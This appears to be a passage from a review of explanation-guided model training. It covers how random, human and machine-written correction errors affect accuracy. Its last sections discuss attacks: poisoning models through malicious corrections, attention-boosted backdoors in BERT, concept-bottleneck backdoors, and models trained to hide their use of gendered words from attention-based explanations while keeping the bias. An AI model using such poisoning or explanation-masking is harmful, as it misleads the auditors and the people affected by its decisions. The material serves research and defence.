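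Random corrections also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 71.4% to 69.7% on CLEVR-XAI and from 51.8% to 49.8% on GQA, while human corrections raised it. A developer with only ordinary validation data would have noticed this problem, but not the one caused by inverted corrections in the two-feature model.

Ying and colleagues then used random corrections in one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI and human corrections in the other three. With human corrections in all four terms, shifted accuracy was 43.8%. It fell to 36.7% with random corrections in the sufficiency term, 39.6% in the alignment term and 41.9% in the uncertainty term. Random corrections in the invariance term did no harm (44.2%).

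The sufficiency term is probably the most vulnerable because a random correction can hide the object that the question is about. The model must then answer correctly without seeing the evidence, so it learns to guess from the question. In this experiment, the same objects stayed hidden throughout training. When Ying and colleagues instead hid a new random selection each time, and used no other extra term, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.1%. Random hiding can therefore help training, but repeating the same mistake on the same image is harmful.

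HINT and SCR gained little in these tests even with human corrections. On CLEVR-XAI, HINT scored 38.0% and SCR 37.3%, against 36.8% for the unguided model. On VQA-HAT, where the main results leave out yes/no and number questions, both scored slightly below the unguided model. This fits the finding that their gains on VQA-CPv2 came almost entirely from yes/no questions.

### Losses with sensible corrections

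Even reasonable corrections can reduce accuracy below that of the unguided model. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from two imaging centres. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, while in the test data 90% came from the other. The two centres' images differ in regions far from the lungs, and earlier networks had relied on the patient's shoulder, so the researchers masked everything outside a central circle as irrelevant.

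AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over ten runs, the unguided network scored 0.70 (standard deviation 0.05) and RRR scored 0.57 (standard deviation 0.09). GradMask, a similar gradient penalty, scored 0.74 with the same masks, so the masks can't fully explain RRR's low score. When the condition was equally common at both centres, RRR and the unguided network both scored 0.93.

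Poor tuning may explain part of the loss. Viviano and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.0001 to 10, and a value near the bottom of that range should nearly reproduce the unguided network. But they chose the settings using a single random seed, and RRR's results varied considerably between runs.

A second dataset had boxes around signs of pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The unguided network scored 0.20, because the relation between direction and disease was reversed at test. RRR scored 0.21. A third method, ActDiff, penalises differences between the network's internal features for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside the boxes shuffled. It scored 0.68. However, on a version of the data without the shortcut, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. Someone who had tested ActDiff only on that version might have attributed the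 drop to badly drawn boxes.

A model's performance can improve even as its explanations agree less with the human ones. ActDiff more than tripled AUC on the pneumonia images with the shortcut, but its input-gradient maps overlapped slightly less with the boxes than the unguided network's did (0.08 against 0.10). VisFIS raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, while the average rank correlation between its explanations and the human ones fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Ying and colleagues found that agreement with human explanations predicts a right answer only if the model's explanation is faithful. Among highly faithful explanations, the chance of a right answer ranged from about 12.5% with the worst agreement to about 90% with the best, while among unfaithful ones agreement made practically no difference.

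### Are the human corrections good enough for the comparison?

If the human corrections are mostly noise, nonsense corrections can work just as well, even when the method uses corrections effectively. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that this is a serious problem in visual question answering. The models in these studies receive a list of objects from a detector rather than the raw image, and software marks an object as relevant if its position overlaps with the region a person indicated.

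Reich and Schultz found that the detector's output contained everything needed to answer only 30% of their GQA training questions. Matching by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content. If the question is about a cow and the detector has mislabelled the cow, a correct human annotation trains the model to rely on the wrong object.

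They repaired the training data by adding missing objects and fixing wrong labels, then marked relevant objects either by position alone or by position and content. AttAlign is a simple method that rewards attention to the marked objects. The table shows shifted accuracy, in percent, on test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

| Method | Standard training data | Repaired data, marked by position | Repaired data, marked by position and content |
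|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| AttAlign | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

With the fully repaired data, VisFIS's gain over the unguided model grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and HINT's small loss became a gain of 1.6 points. Shrestha and colleagues may therefore have underestimated HINT and SCR because the human corrections they used were poor. This evidence only partly answers their findings, because Reich and Schultz compared good corrections with mediocre ones, not random ones. The repairs also brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose attention maps Shrestha and colleagues used for HINT. Reich and Schultz suggest that this is because VQA-HAT's image annotations are too sparse and its questions too loosely tied to particular objects.

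In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether models that answered correctly had relied on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, a standard model answered 14% of the questions correctly while relying on the relevant objects and another 36% correctly without relying on them. A model can thus do well on this test without learning anything from corrections to its explanations, so equal accuracy after training with human and random scores is weak evidence about which regions the models used.

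GQA-AUG is a stricter test that keeps the question but changes the relevant object in the picture, and therefore the answer. For example, a cat might be replaced with a dog. The same standard model scored 16% on the altered pictures, and 64% after training on repaired data. A random control would be more informative on such a test than on VQA-CPv2.

### Corrections of intermediate quality

Later experiments have used corrections that are neither expert nor random. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) rewarded networks for matching maps of the regions that people had used to classify an image. They also tried replacing these maps with automatic outlines of the whole face, iris or chest region. For one type of network, AUC on synthetic faces was 0.53 without guidance, 0.62 with outlines and 0.71 with human maps. The corresponding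 values on chest X-rays were 0.734, 0.739 and 0.762. The crude outlines therefore produced just under half the gain from human maps on faces and about a fifth on X-rays.

*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared four automatic sources of corrections for Qwen3-VL 8B, a current vision-language model. The training loss included the squared difference between the model's attention and the marked region. Three sources were existing models that drew boxes around the relevant region. The fourth, CSGR, paints over parts of an image and marks those whose removal lowers two other models' confidence in the right answer. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the automatic and human marks, divided by the total area they cover together. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on answers alone.

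| Source of corrections | Overlap with human marks | Familiar data (NaturalBench) | Unfamiliar data (BLINK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisCoT | 0.20 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.38 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Molmo2 | 0.63 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| CSGR | 0.74 | +3.5 | +2.5 |

The two sources that matched human marks worst made the model less accurate than no corrections, even though Jojic and colleagues tuned the weight of the corrections separately for each source. This agrees with VisFIS but not with the results for HINT and SCR. The comparison is limited because the overlap figures come from 50 questions for which CSGR produced a mark, and because CSGR follows the outlines of objects while the other sources draw boxes. It also included no random source to show how much of the gain depended on content.

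*Seeing but Not Believing*, a 2025 study of vision-language models, found that their deeper layers already concentrate on the regions that hold the evidence. Corrections that mark the right regions may therefore help these models less than others, and corrections that mark the wrong ones may do more harm by pulling attention away from the evidence.

### Immunity and insensitivity

On VQA-CPv2, HINT and SCR appear immune to bad corrections, since even inverted scores did not reduce their overall accuracy. But good corrections achieved no more than bad ones, so the immunity has little value. Splitting the gain over the unguided model into two parts makes this clear:

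$$\text{human}-\text{unguided}=(\text{random}-\text{unguided})+(\text{human}-\text{random})$$

Of HINT's 8.1-point gain, random scores also provide 8.0 points, and only 0.1 depends on the content of the corrections. For VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI, random scores cause a loss of 3.5 points, while content adds 10.5, for a net gain of 7.0. The content-dependent part measures how strongly a method responds to the content of corrections, and a large value means that good corrections can help and bad ones can hurt.

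HINT hardly changed which regions the model used. The rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human ones rose from 0.01 without guidance to only 0.10 with human scores. Fewer than 30% of the model's correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. Similarly, RRR with correct boxes changed AUC on the pneumonia images by only 0.01, so wrong boxes would probably have changed it little too. A researcher who tested only wrong boxes could have reported that RRR was robust.

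The invariance term in VisFIS also worked at least as well with random corrections as with human ones, so there is no sign that it made use of the human corrections when combined with the other three terms. In the experiments on repaired data, the methods that benefited most from good marks also lost most when the marks were less accurate. Marking by position alone lowered the scores of VisFIS by 2.4 points and AttAlign by 2.2, but HINT by only 0.7 and SCR by 0.4.

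If a method tolerated bad corrections, random corrections would leave accuracy no lower than it was without guidance, and human corrections would raise it well above the level reached with random ones. RRR came close to this on DecoyMNIST, but only with arbitrary masks that avoided the digit.

Random corrections can also help a method that responds to their content. In the two-feature model, RRR improves shifted accuracy even when half the masks are inverted, but accuracy is another 13 points higher when all the masks are correct. A researcher who saw only the first improvement might conclude that the content of the corrections was irrelevant.

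A method that does poorly with random corrections may still cope with occasional errors, because a correct majority can outweigh them. Purely random corrections have no such majority, so VisFIS's loss of 3.5 points on CLEVR-XAI is weak evidence of how much it would lose with annotators who are usually right.

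## Errors in corrections given by people, and their effect on models

Corrections from people who are trying to help contain fewer mistakes than random corrections, but the mistakes people share don't cancel out. To measure how these mistakes affect a model, researchers would have to compare people's corrections with the right ones and also retrain a model on them, but they have usually done only one.

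### How much of the evidence involves real people

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair language models. Ten took the feedback from real people, four took it from simulated users, and one did not report its source. Three of the four simulations were about finding wrong labels, so only the one by Teso and Kersting simulated corrections to words. Most of the evidence for language models up to 2021 therefore comes from real people, whereas in image experiments a program usually generates the masks.

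Most of the 15 studies report only the model's performance before and after the feedback, or compare versions of a single method, so they do not show how many of the corrections were wrong. The tasks were also fairly easy. Five studies used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts in which a punctuation mark can indicate the topic because of one author's writing habits. People can easily see that punctuation has nothing to do with the topic. They probably make more mistakes when an irrelevant feature looks relevant.

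### How accurately people correct an explanation

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of these errors. The 713 participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face. A blue box supposedly marked the region that had led a classifier to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, but they could not resize it. The classifier did not exist, so the experiments measured the quality of corrections but not their effect on a model.

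In both experiments, 60% of the boxes in the sessions analysed were exactly right. The others covered either a quarter of the face or none of it. The score is the share of the true face region that the participant's final box covered. The starting value in the table is the score someone would have got by confirming every box, which follows from the design.

| Images | Experiment 1, start | Experiment 1, corrected | Experiment 2, start | Experiment 2, corrected |
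|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Box correct at the start | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Box wrong at the start | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Easy images | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Hard images | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Pesenti and colleagues describe the quality of the feedback as generally satisfactory, and this seems right for easy images. On hard images, participants improved the incorrect boxes but moved so many of the correct ones that the average quality of the boxes fell slightly.

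These scores are not a general estimate of how often people are wrong, because the researchers chose the hard images for people's poor results on them in a pilot study, and six seconds is a short time. The averages also don't distinguish between small and large errors. Moving a 4 by 4 square one column to the side leaves an overlap of 0.75, which is also the average for three perfect boxes and one complete miss.

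The experiments mainly tested whether the order of cases affects the corrections. In the first experiment, three groups saw the same 40 images in different orders. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed at 60%. The groups' average scores were 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. In the second experiment, the participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions, and all three groups scored 0.78 in the second session, whatever they had seen in the first.

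The order of cases had its clearest effect on hard images with wrong boxes. Corrections from participants who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's box by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. Because even this difference was small, a developer can probably choose the order of cases for other reasons.

The model's mistakes had some influence on the corrections. In the first experiment, if participants had moved every wrong box exactly onto the face, the average overlap with the model's box would have been 0.13. The actual average was 0.14 on easy images and 0.22 on hard ones. When people were unsure where the face was, they tended to leave the box closer to where the model had put it.

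### Why people who know the answer can give a wrong reason

People who know the right label can still correct an explanation badly. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) draws on psychological research to argue that explaining something requires a deeper understanding than predicting it. For example, most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why.

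One of Tan's examples comes from a dataset in which people explain why one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the second says that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. The label is right, but the reason is irrelevant, and a model that learned from it would focus on the spectators.

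According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, a 2021 study by Ghai and colleagues found that people usually give feedback only on the few features that differ most from their expectations. People were also poor at adjusting a feature's importance by the right amount. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) reports that some users of an email sorter did not understand why the absence of a word could make the program more certain. Such users are unlikely to correct a model that relies too heavily on missing words.

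The instructions given to annotators can also cause errors. Tan compares two projects that collected explanations for sentiment labels. One asked annotators to highlight the most important words and phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid a film, while the other asked them to highlight all the words that reflected the sentiment. If the training software treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, the first instruction produces over-broad corrections even when annotators follow it perfectly. In a dataset of personal attacks, a harmless comment contains nothing to highlight, so the same software would mark the whole comment as irrelevant.

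### Accuracy after retraining

Three studies retrained models on people's corrections and also reported how the models performed without them. The first, *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020), asked crowd workers to review 20 emails about hockey or baseball. One group named the three most useful words in each email and the sport each word indicated. Another group only confirmed or corrected the labels. The classifier was naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. The researchers raised the weight of each word a participant named by 20% for the chosen sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. They tested a weak model trained on 16 emails and a strong one trained on 200.

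The second study, *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023), recruited 12 developers to use DeepFuse, a program for correcting importance maps. Most of them had experience with image networks. The network classified photographs as showing a man or a woman. In the training data, a green star appeared on a third of the pictures of men and on none of the pictures of women. The participants looked for maps that highlighted irrelevant objects and redrew the region that the network should use, with the software suggesting boundaries.

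*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) collected corrections in words from 26 non-experts. They compared pictures that a model had classified correctly with ones it had got wrong, then named something that the wrong ones had in common. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture, used this phrase to divide one class's training images into two groups. The program then retrained the model's last layer to reduce the loss of whichever group had the higher loss. The two datasets were Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, and CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

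The table gives accuracy for the first three rows and worst-group accuracy for the last two. The fourth column shows the best result from labels alone, which for the emails comes from the participants who gave only labels.

| Task | People giving corrections | Initial model | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, weak model | 59 crowd workers | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
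| Emails, strong model | 60 crowd workers | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Photographs of men and women | 12 developers | 47.6% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 26 non-experts | 63.4% | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| CelebA | The same 26 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 83.7% |

Corrections helped in every row, but the gain over the best alternative was usually much smaller than the gain over the initial model. For the emails, the gain over the best alternative was 2.6 points with the weak model and 0.7 with the strong one.

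If individual participants' results followed a bell curve with the published standard deviation of 0.8 points, about one person in 25 would have made the strong email model worse, and practically nobody would have made the weak model worse.

The email task suited human feedback. When asked for the right labels, participants gave wrong answers only 1% of the time and answered "not sure" 8% of the time. A wrongly chosen word also had a limited effect, because it changed only one of the model's many word weights, by 20%. The study does not report how many of the chosen words were bad. With the weak model, 77% of the chosen words were not among the model's three most important words in the email, but this measures disagreement with a poor model rather than error.

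Showing participants the model's explanation changed the final accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but it did affect which words they chose. With the strong model, 52% of the words chosen by people who saw the explanation matched the model's own, compared with 40% among those who didn't. With the weak model, the figures were 28% and 21%. Some corrections therefore probably repeat what the model already uses.

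In the DeepFuse study, fine-tuning without corrections accounted for 31.4 of the 35.4 points gained. Stars appeared only on women in both the photographs that participants inspected and the test photographs. If the fine-tuning used the inspected photographs, the network could have learned from the labels alone that a star no longer indicates a man. The corrections added about 4 points, and all 12 participants' models beat the one without corrections.

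Sun and colleagues did not measure errors in the redrawn regions, although six participants said that deciding on the right region was subjective. They also used a training method designed for inexact and incomplete boundaries, so other methods might have gained less from the same corrections.

The results for Clarify are also a best case because participants could write several phrases, and the published averages use only the one that gave each person the highest worst-group accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the groups can't choose a phrase this way. Even with this selection, the standard deviation on Waterbirds was 9.0 points, so the best phrases of roughly a quarter of the participants probably did no better than labels alone.

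Many phrases named the real shortcut, such as "forest", "water" or "men". Others, including "eyes", "people" and "been generated by ai", seem barely related to it. Lee and colleagues list these phrases but do not report how models trained on the less relevant ones performed.

The gain on Waterbirds came with a drop in average accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%. A phrase from one of the researchers lowered the average to 83.8%, so inexperience does not explain the drop. The best non-expert did better than the researcher on both measures, with a worst-group accuracy of 82.5% and an average of 90.7%.

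Clarify's design also makes one kind of mistake nearly harmless. A participant who writes "women" instead of "men" has named the wrong group as the problem, but the phrase still divides the pictures into roughly the same two groups, and the training procedure treats both groups the same way.

Earlier studies with text models also found benefits. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which crowd workers inspected explanations for ten posts from 20 Newsgroups and identified words that should not matter. The researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds. In EluciDebug, a 2015 program by Kulesza and colleagues, users could change the importance of words directly. Smith-Renner and colleagues report that these users corrected the classifier's mistakes better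 than people who had neither explanations nor a way to give feedback on words.

### How a sensible correction can make a model worse

Smith-Renner and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ahn and colleagues, *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, as a case in which user feedback lowered a system's performance. A year later, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues let people give a classifier keywords in real time while it still had little training data. Accuracy improved, but the classifier's behavior often fluctuated widely at first, probably because it had too few labeled examples to counterbalance a badly chosen keyword.

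In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) used simulations and experiments with people to study what happens when users choose which features a sentiment classifier should use. On average, the users' changes did not improve the model, and they could make it generalise worse. The researchers warn that fast, repeated editing is dangerous if it encourages people to fix individual cases without considering the whole dataset.

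People can give mistaken corrections when a word predicts the opposite of what they expect. Qu, Arguello and Wang note that in product reviews, "problems" predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied customers often write "no problems". Suppose a model classifies a complaint about "constant problems" as positive, and the explanation highlights "problems". To a user who sees this, marking the word as negative seems sensible, and it corrects the classification of that review.

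Suppose this word decides the prediction in 20 other reviews because their remaining words are evenly balanced. If 14 of these reviews are positive, the original model gets 14 right, but after the user's change it gets only 6 right. If the user had removed the word instead, the model would have had to guess and got about 10 right.

The user was right about the complaint, but a model that treats each word separately can't represent "problems, unless 'no' comes before it". The software therefore turned a valid reason about one review into a false rule about all of them. The result also depends on where people will use the model. If "no problems" is common only in the training data, the same change could improve accuracy on shifted data.

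Repeated editing adds a risk of overfitting. Some changes will happen to correct an error the user sees without being useful in general. A user who keeps every change that seems to work is in effect fitting the model to the few cases they have seen. If those cases come from the training data, the user may also confirm accidental patterns that the model has already learned from them, so the same data influence the model twice.

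Two differences may explain why the email corrections helped while the sentiment edits did not. First, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied all the corrections after the session, so participants could not keep adjusting words until a particular email was classified correctly. Second, a word such as "goalie" indicates hockey in almost any sentence, whereas many sentiment words depend on the surrounding words for their meaning. Neither study tested these explanations.

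Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend that software show how each direct change to a model affects overall performance, so that users can undo harmful changes. This would reveal the damage in the example above. But if the software measures performance on ordinary validation data, it would also encourage users to keep any change that strengthens a shortcut.

### Explanations written by machines

Developers increasingly train AI models on explanations written by other models. These are often reasoning traces, which describe in words how to get from the input to the answer. *Reason or Recite* (Kulkarni, 2026) audited a dataset of 44,040 questions and answers about 3,670 traffic videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro had described each video, and Gemma-4 had turned the descriptions into questions, answers and reasoning traces.

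Kulkarni found four kinds of defects and then had a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewrite all the traces. Kulkarni gave the model the video, the question, the official answer and the old trace, and required it to keep the answer unchanged, list visible evidence with times, and separate this evidence from what it inferred.

| Defect | Frequency in the original data | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The trace refers to captions or notes that the trained model will never see | At least 10.1% of traces for scene descriptions, about 1% overall | Removed by the new format |
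| Times appear in inconsistent formats | Four formats, often mixed within one item | One format in over 99% of traces |
| The annotation contradicts the video | Found in a small manual sample, no rate given | Wrong answers kept |
| The trace makes claims without citing any moment in the video | 33.1%, leaving out scene descriptions | 0.2% |

The fourth defect is most serious for questions whose answer is "no". Establishing that a collision never happened requires checking the whole video, but 46.1% of the traces for such answers didn't cite any time in the video. A model trained on these traces learns to answer without looking for evidence.

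The contradictions are probably the hardest to remove. All the questions about a video come from the same description, so a single invented event affects all of them. In one case, a whole set of questions assumed a collision that never happened. Because the rewriting model had to keep the official answers, it would have had to find evidence for this collision. A false explanation that cites exact times may be more convincing than a vague one. Kulkarni says the improved figures describe the structure of the traces and don't show that the cited observations are correct.

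Kulkarni trained the same model either on the answers alone or on both the answers and the rewritten traces. With the traces, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 97.1% on 140 yes/no questions (two more correct answers) and from 94.3% to 100% on 70 multiple-choice questions (four more). On yes/no questions that also required an explanation, the score for similarity to a reference answer fell from 0.697 to 0.646. On two other kinds of open questions, the score rose by less than 0.02.

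The comparison suggests that rewritten explanations can help when only the final answer counts. It does not show how much damage the original defects did, because Kulkarni did not train a model on the original traces.

Machine-written descriptions of a model's failures have similar weaknesses. Lee and colleagues tested Bias-to-Text, a program that finds words associated with a model's errors, on several ImageNet classes. Its top suggestions often just described the class, such as "goat" for pictures of bighorn sheep. Retraining with them slightly lowered average accuracy on the difficult groups they identified, from 45.2% to 44.3%. Retraining with phrases that the researchers had written using Clarify raised accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7%. The groups differed, and the higher starting accuracy on those found by Bias-to-Text suggests that it had found less serious failures.

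### How real errors differ from simulated ones

Experiments that damage masks on purpose usually apply the same fault to every image. People make many more errors on some images than on others, as the scores on easy and hard faces show. If the hard images in a real dataset belong mostly to one group, such as one class or one type of patient, the errors will be concentrated in that group, and most of the damage might not show up in average accuracy.

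Simulated incomplete corrections also differ from those people give, because they leave out part of a uniform shortcut, such as half of a grey square, while people tend to leave out whole features that don't surprise them. A network learns little about an unmarked patch of background from a correction that marks a watermark as irrelevant, so the good results with half masks probably overstate how well these methods cope with real omissions.

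Simulated users also don't react to explanations as people do. A program given the right mask supplies it whatever the model highlights, whereas people sometimes "correct" an explanation that was already right. If someone moves a correct box partly off a face, a method that penalises everything outside the box will penalise part of the face. The simulated equivalent is a misplaced mask, but experimenters have misplaced masks regardless of whether the model's explanation was right.

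In the simulations, over-broad masks did the most harm. In practice, such masks can come from badly drawn outlines or from annotators who highlight too little. Researchers can simulate incomplete highlighting by keeping only the most obvious parts of complete highlights and marking everything else as irrelevant.

The studies of real people do not report how often people give fully inverted corrections. A user who changes "problems" into a negative word inverts the correction for a single feature, and has a good reason for doing so. Many users could have the same reason, so collecting more corrections might make this error more influential. Machine-written explanations can be even more uniform, because one false description can affect every question about a video. Simulations that add independent random errors to each correction will underestimate the damage from such shared mistakes.

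## Malicious corrections compared with label poisoning

An attacker can cause shared errors like these on purpose. The attacker considered here can submit corrections but can't change the training inputs or their labels. One example is a contractor who draws masks on scans that a hospital has already labelled. A label poisoner, by contrast, changes the labels and leaves the explanations alone. An attacker who submits corrections might want to lower the model's accuracy, make it rely on a chosen feature, or keep its explanations from showing that it still uses a feature it shouldn't.

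Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of such an attack on a model trained with XIL or RRR. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023, revised 2025) lists the ten most common attacks on explanations, and none uses user corrections. The attackers it describes alter the inputs, the training data, the model or the explanation method to mislead whoever reads the explanation. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ask who would gain from misleading explanations. Their manipulator is the organisation that provides the explanation, such as a bank that wants to hide discrimination from a rejected loan applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) considers malicious users of interactive explanations, but only as people who might copy the model or game its decisions.

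*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, November 2026) still listed training on deliberately uninformative or implausible explanations as future work. Most of what follows about malicious corrections is therefore inferred from experiments with accidental errors, from calculations and from related attacks.

### What each attacker can change

An attacker could probably lower a model's accuracy by tampering with either labels or corrections. Enlarged masks and random corrections have lowered accuracy in experiments, and a malicious annotator could submit both. But those experiments damaged every correction, which one attacker among many honest annotators could not do.

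The two kinds of access differ more when the attacker wants the model to rely on a particular feature. False labels can make a useless feature predictive. Suppose the two-feature model has a third input, a watermark that is present (+1) or absent (−1) at random, regardless of the true label. A label poisoner relabels a random 10% of the training examples to match the watermark. Half of those examples already had the matching label, so only 5% of all labels become false, and the model gives the watermark a weight of 0.10.

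An attacker who submits RRR masks can't achieve this. Even if they mark everything except the watermark as irrelevant in every example, the watermark's weight stays at zero, because using it would not help the model predict the labels. Under RRR, the attacker can only promote a feature that already predicts the labels, whereas the squared-distance reward can put a large weight on pure noise if the masks mark it as relevant.

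This limit gives less protection than it seems to, because people use corrections mainly on data that contain shortcuts. In the Waterbirds experiment of Rao and colleagues, masks meant for a different task pointed at the background and lowered accuracy by about 6 points. This is the closest result to an attack that steers an image model towards a chosen feature.

Backdoor attacks on text models provide related evidence. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) reports that adding a loss on the model's attention can make such attacks more effective with less training. Attention is the weight a network gives each word when combining words, and people often read it as an explanation. The result suggests that training on explanations can strengthen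 a model's reliance on a chosen feature. However, this attacker controls the whole training procedure and can put triggers in the texts.

With CAIPI, someone who is only allowed to submit corrections can still add false data, because the program turns corrections into training images.

### What an auditor of the data would see

False masks are harder to detect than false labels. An auditor can easily see that a picture of a 3 is labeled 8, but checking a mask requires deciding which pixels are relevant to the answer. Honest masks also vary, so an unusual mask is only weak evidence of malice.

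Researchers have exploited this ambiguity in concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes that people can understand, such as a bird's beak length or wing colour, and then predict the species from those attributes. The models learn the attributes from human annotations, which are another kind of human-supplied explanation. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered a few attributes in some training records so that the model would later predict the attacker's chosen class whenever the same combination appeared. They argue that auditors would struggle to notice this, because a dataset can have hundreds of attributes and honest annotations are often incomplete, inaccurate or subjective.

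Their attack mainly used records whose class labels they had also changed, so it doesn't show what false attributes could do alone. The attacker also had full access to the training data. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) later proposed ConceptGuard, a defence against this kind of attack.

A developer can look for false labels by training a model and inspecting the examples whose labels it fits worst. The same check fails for corrections, because a useful correction is supposed to conflict with the model's explanation. In the unguided two-feature model, the shortcut's weight is four times that of the core feature, so a correct mask produces an RRR penalty 16 times as large as an inverted mask. A program that discarded the corrections with the largest penalties would remove correct masks before inverted ones.

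Comparing annotators is also easier with labels. Two careful people should give a picture of a 3 the same label, but the masks they draw will match only partly. A developer could instead retrain the model without one contributor's corrections and check whether accuracy on shifted data improves. This requires shifted test data, and removing one contributor may change little if several accounts submit the same false correction.

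Explanations can sometimes help an auditor find poisoned training data. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that language models with backdoors gave irrational explanations for inputs containing the trigger. But Baniecki and Biecek describe backdoors that change the prediction without changing the explanation, so a normal explanation doesn't show that a model is safe.

### How many submissions an attacker needs

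A malicious correction is offset mainly by the honest corrections, which may be few, whereas all the other labels in the dataset help offset a false label. RRR, for example, needed masks on only a few dozen of the 60,000 DecoyMNIST images.

The two-feature model shows how much this can matter. Suppose it is trained on 60,000 examples, 50 of which have honest masks that mark the shortcut, and λ is set to 1,000 so that these few masks have an effect. An attacker then gives other examples masks that mark the core feature as irrelevant.

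| Honest masks | Malicious masks | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% | 54% |
| 50 | 0 | 96% | 74% |
| 50 | 50 | 98% | 64% |
| 450 | 0 | 87% | 84% |
| 450 | 50 | 89% | 83% |

With 50 honest masks, the attacker's 50 masks remove half of the benefit. They also raise ordinary accuracy, so a developer who checked only that would think the attacker's masks had helped. Fifty false labels would lower shifted accuracy by less than a point, even if the attacker picked the examples well, because they would make up less than 0.1% of all labels. The attacker's advantage nearly disappears with 450 honest masks. These figures come from a linear model, and no published experiment seems to compare the two attacks on the same network.

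The training loop may also help an attacker choose corrections, because it shows the model's explanation in every round. The explanation can reveal which features the model uses and whether the last corrections had the intended effect. People who supply only labels don't normally see this information. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, note that adversaries can use explanations to find a model's weaknesses and plan attacks, including poisoning. Nobody has measured how much seeing explanations would help someone who submits malicious corrections.

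### Explanations that look innocent

An attacker may be able to hide a model's bias with an accurate correction. Suppose a hiring model uses applicants' gender. An honest person would mark words such as "she" and "Mr." as irrelevant, and so would an attacker who only wanted to remove gender from the explanations. If training removes gender from the explanations but not from the decisions, the correction hides the bias, and an auditor will find nothing wrong with the correction itself.

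Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can keep using words while giving them almost no attention. They trained text models with a penalty on the attention given to listed words. One task was to decide from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, was 96.4% accurate with the gendered words and 93.3% accurate when they were hidden. With the penalty, attention on these words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

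Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each version, with words highlighted according to attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the penalised model's.

The network could do this because it passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention. In another task, identifying a person's gender from a biography, it still got over 99% of cases right when the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training. A simpler network that doesn't pass information between words compensated for low attention on the pronouns by enlarging its internal representation of them.

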